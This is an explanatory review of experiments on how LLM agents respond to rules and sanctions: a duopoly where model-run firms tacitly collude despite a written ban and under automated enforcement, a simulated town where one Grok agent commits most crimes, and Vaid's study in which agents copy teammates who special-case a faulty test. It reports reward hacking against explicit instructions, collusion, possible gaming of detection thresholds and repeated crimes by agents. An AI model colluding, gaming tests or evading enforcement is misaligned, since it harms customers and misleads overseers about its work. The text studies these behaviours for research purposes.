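*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates a duopoly in which a language model runs each of the two firms. Every round, the models decide how much to produce of two goods. The more they produce, the lower the price. Each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival can, so the firms can collude without communicating if each makes only that good.

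The experiment replicates an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which each good sells for 100 minus half the total quantity made, and a unit costs a firm 40 for one good and 50 for the other. Firms that compete each make 46.7 units of their cheaper good and 26.7 of the other, and earn 1,444 a round. If they collude by dividing the market, each makes 60 units of only its cheaper good and earns 1,800, a gain of 356. A firm could earn an extra 200 in a single round by breaking the arrangement and making 20 units of its rival's good, so the arrangement lasts only if the firms take later rounds into account.

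Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rule. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on collusion. In the third, a program checked their output every round for signs of market division. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Each round, both firms' prompts included their current status, the penalties and how to return to good standing.

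With Lin and colleagues' figures, the smallest of these fines is 35% of 1,800, or 630. Under the deterrence rule, this fine makes collusion unprofitable if the probability of detection is above 356/630, or about 57%. For the largest fine, 1,800, the probability only has to be above about 20%.

Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper grades collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialise and dominate the market for a good than competing firms do.

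| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The written ban brought no reliable improvement, as the deterrence rule predicts for an unenforced ban. Under the ban, the average grade for two Grok firms fell from 3.2 to 2.4, while the average for two GPT-5 Mini firms rose from 2.9 to 3.6. With 15 runs of each, much of either change could be due to chance.

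Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing agents behaved differently, obeying a bare command 98% of the time. One reason may be that the firms could earn more by colluding in every round, and saw those profits in their records. Another may be that buying from an uncertified vendor is a single, recognisable act, whereas dividing a market takes two firms many rounds of decisions, so a firm could end up doing it without choosing to break the ban.

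Enforcement worked, but announcing it was seldom enough. The program took action against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines in total, and the first sanction typically took effect around the fifth round. Most pairs therefore broke the rule before they complied with it.

The program also penalises the same two things that the grades measure, specialisation and dominance. Two firms could satisfy both the checks and the grades by splitting each good evenly while keeping total output low and prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game the thresholds. Total profits fell by 16% under enforcement, but fines account for some of the drop, so it is unclear how much customers would have gained.

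### Punishment in a simulated town

*Guardrails Between Agents* tested sanctions in a much less structured setting. Ten agents live in a simulated town, where they can work, talk, vote, and commit four kinds of crime: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin ran every agent on a Grok model because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier version of the town. Two of them designed the protocol they were testing, and all three designed the rule system that runs on it. They preregistered each study and published every run.

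The protocol records each action as a signed entry and can refuse a forbidden action before it takes effect, which is called regimentation. By design, regimentation allowed no crimes in eight runs, but the agents still attempted 124. In another version, the town allowed a limited number of each crime, and agents in one run reached the limit on intimidation and then started punching.

To test punishment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues let the crimes happen and allowed victims and witnesses to report them from anywhere. In one condition, reports succeeded about as often as police clear up such crimes in New South Wales. In the other, the signed record proved every report of a real crime. Agents committed 154 crimes across five runs of the first condition and 118 across five runs of the second.

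One agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of these 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the sanctioned agent typically offended again one hour of game time later, on its next turn. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. It therefore resembles the troll who speeds in order to be fined more than an agent that breaks rules for gain.

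Even an agent that cared only about the game's rewards might have kept intimidating others. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, which raised its wages, while a proven report reduced its influence by 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected sanction was 0.33 × 210 = 69 points when proof was certain and about 34 when it depended on witnesses, both less than the 80 gained. To deter intimidation, agents would have had to report 38% of crimes with certain proof, or 78% with witnesses. Anchor's persistence is therefore consistent with both the deterrence rule and a love of conflict.

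The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it was certain. In an earlier study with the same town, they committed 39 with no enforcement, 18 with witnesses and 9 with certain proof. The deterrence rule would predict these drops, but the numbers are small and come from only five runs per condition.

Reporting was also risky. In the study where agents could report from anywhere, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, which gives a self-interested witness another reason to stay silent. In another study, agents kept reporting even though it was useless. A dishonest organisation ran the town and rejected all 42 complaints against its own agents, yet complaints from the other organisations' agents rose from three on the first day to 24 on the second. These agents had suffered more crimes by then, but an agent that learned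 from results would have expected another complaint to achieve nothing.

### Why sanctions worked in one experiment and not another

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Duopoly | Town | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's goal | Profit | Set by its profile (for Anchor, conflict) | None stated, but the prompt explains the payoffs |
| Who detects violations | A program, every round | Victims and witnesses | Every member of the group |
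| Who pays for punishment | Nobody | Nobody, but reporters risk revenge | The punisher |
| What the agent sees | Its current status, the penalties and 30 rounds of market history | A general statement of how enforcement works | Its last five rounds, including punishments received |
| Effect of sanctions | Large fall in collusion | None on the main offender | Varies between models |

The most important difference is probably the agents' goals. A fine reduces profit, which was the firms' goal. Anchor's goal was to create conflict, and it could succeed at that even if it lost influence. A larger fine might have deterred an agent that wanted influence, but there is no reason to expect it to deter Anchor.

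The expected sanction also differed in size. In the duopoly, fines could exceed the gain from collusion at fairly modest detection rates, and the program that detected collusion was not subject to fatigue. In the town, most crimes went unreported, so offenders gained on average.

Memory and notices may also affect compliance. The firms kept written plans and lessons from earlier rounds, and every prompt included their status. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that a punished agent may not remember its punishment, so the sanction can't influence its next decision. But the duopoly's notices also included instructions for getting back into good standing, and no condition sent the notices without the fines. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the repeated, specific instructions and not from the fines. Running the duopoly with notices and a fine of zero would test this. In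 the town, researchers could replace Anchor with an agent that wants influence and then raise the sanction from 210 to, say, 500.

### Copying a teammate's violation

In the decision rules described so far, one agent's violation affects another mainly through payoffs or beliefs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents simply copy what they see. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and required them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which broke the rule 7% of the time when working alone.

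In teams, agents could open a record showing whether each piece of their teammates' code had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat produced most of the effect. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time with none in the record, 86% with one and 94% with three.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see that a cheat had been accepted. This may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Opus model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

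A purely self-interested agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted could also lower its estimate of the chance of detection, but seeing a teammate punished should then raise that estimate. Such learning can't easily explain the results of two experiments. In one, the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, yet copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In the other, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats cheated anyway.

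Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, which fits the difference between accepted and penalised cheats. Or they may learn a working method from the record, which would explain why they also copy rejected cheats. When agents working alone saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, cheating rose only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, so the method alone had a much smaller effect. Both explanations are probably partly right.

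We can add this effect to the deterrence rule by letting the cost of breaking the norm, m, depend on what the agent has seen. If b is the reduction in that cost when a violation is in view, the agent violates when

g > ps + m − b.

Most of the reduction comes from the first example. For GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the log-odds of cheating by 4.1, and two more added only 0.9.

Imitation makes enforcement more valuable than a calculation for a single agent suggests, because preventing one violation also prevents those that would have followed from it. If six agents see each violation, and seeing it raises each one's chance of violating by q, then each violation leads to 6q more on average, and the number of violations grows when q is above 1/6.

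Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The early cheating can't have been mostly imitation, because the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail a faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

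Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In the networks, warnings held the cheating rate to 12% instead of 30%. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record didn't show whether an earlier cheat had succeeded, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. A system that accepts work automatically and audits it later therefore gives a violation time to spread. Nobody has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

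Agents kept cheating mainly while they still had the earlier cheat in memory. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes.

### Who supplies the goal

Anagnou and Salge object that experimenters usually tell agents what to value. They distinguish two kinds of stakes, or things that an agent acts as if it cares about. Stakes can come from the prompt, or they can be "emulated", meaning that the model acquired them in training and carries them from one task to the next.

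The objection clearly applies to the duopoly, where the firms had to maximise profit, and to Anchor, whose profile called for conflict. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, but they explained the payoffs in detail in the prompt and showed each agent its rank in earlier rounds, a hint that it should try to win.

In Vaid's experiment, the agents had no score to maximise and were clearly told not to cheat, so their focus on passing the test probably came largely from training rather than from the prompt. The prompt still had some influence. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this.

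Anagnou and Salge also describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models heard their peers argue for one side of a question with no correct answer, then voted on it in a simulated meeting. Five of the six models voted with their peers more often when social pressure was higher, for example when the ballot was not secret or the vote would count in a performance review, even though nobody had told them to care about their reputation. A designer might therefore deter some norm-breaking by making agents' behavior public, without imposing fines.

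How much the objection matters depends on what the experiment is for. A company that deploys pricing agents will presumably tell them to make money, so the duopoly's goal is realistic. The objection is more serious for agents with vague instructions. Anagnou and Salge's example is a purchasing agent that should "get a good deal" while also trying to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a numerical payoff, so a modeller can't calculate the gain from violation without knowing how the agent weighs the two. Anagnou and Salge propose comparing results from the same task given once with a vague instruction and once with explicit payoffs. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would help show which stage of training produced the stake.

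Their definition of a norm requires that several outcomes be possible and that the agents maintain the regularity themselves, by affecting one another's stakes. In the duopoly, a program imposed the ban on collusion from outside, so complying with it would not count as following a norm. The collusion itself might count, if each firm keeps to its own product because it expects the other to retaliate. One could test this by preventing one firm from reacting to the other and checking whether the market stays divided.

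### Familiar games

A model may recognise a game from its training data and play the textbook answer without working out what the payoffs imply. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* found signs of this in Qwen 2.5 models. The models contributed more to a public good when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, as the theory of repeated games suggests. But they didn't contribute less in the final round, where the theory's argument for defecting starts, even though the prompt clearly identified it. They seem to have responded to the type of game and not to which round they were in.

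Disguising the game is a partial remedy. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a community project, the share of o1-mini's contributions that were 5 tokens or less fell from 69% to 46%. But this result comes from a single run, and a model might recognise the structure of a game however it is described.

A better test is to change the payoffs so that the textbook answer, contributing nothing, is wrong. If the public goods game multiplied contributions by 8 instead of 1.6, each token would return 8/7 (about 1.14) to its giver even in a group of seven, and a selfish agent should contribute everything. An agent that still contributed nothing would be responding to the game's label rather than its incentives. One existing result suggests this can happen, though it also comes from a single run. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised the multiplier to 2.5, which makes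 withholding less profitable, o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 to 1.4.

### Variation between runs

Groups that start with the same rules can end up behaving very differently. In the town study where agents could report only at the police station, the five runs with certain proof had 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes. If runs vary that much, an experimenter would need about 60 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a sanction that halved the average number of crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran five per condition, so they reported no significance tests.

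Agents in the same run influence one another, so adding agents or rounds can't replace adding runs. A run of the public goods game contains 105 contribution decisions, but if one early punishment shapes the rest, they may provide little more evidence than one independent observation. Runs that use the same models aren't fully independent either, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested their result by counting each of the six pairings as one observation. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six. If enforcement had no effect, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 2 in 64, or about 3%. This is much weaker evidence than 90 runs might suggest, but it still favours a real effect.

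The average compliance rate across runs can be misleading. If half the runs end in full compliance and half in none, the average is 50%, even though no run ended at that rate. If the group has several stable outcomes, a designer may be able to influence which one it reaches by controlling the first few rounds.

The variation may disappear in larger groups. In a study by Flint and colleagues, described by Anagnou and Salge, agents earned points by choosing the same word as a partner. Small populations settled on different words in different runs. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word, because interaction amplified a bias in the model. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A norm that survives in half the tests with ten agents could therefore always survive, or always collapse, with ten thousand.
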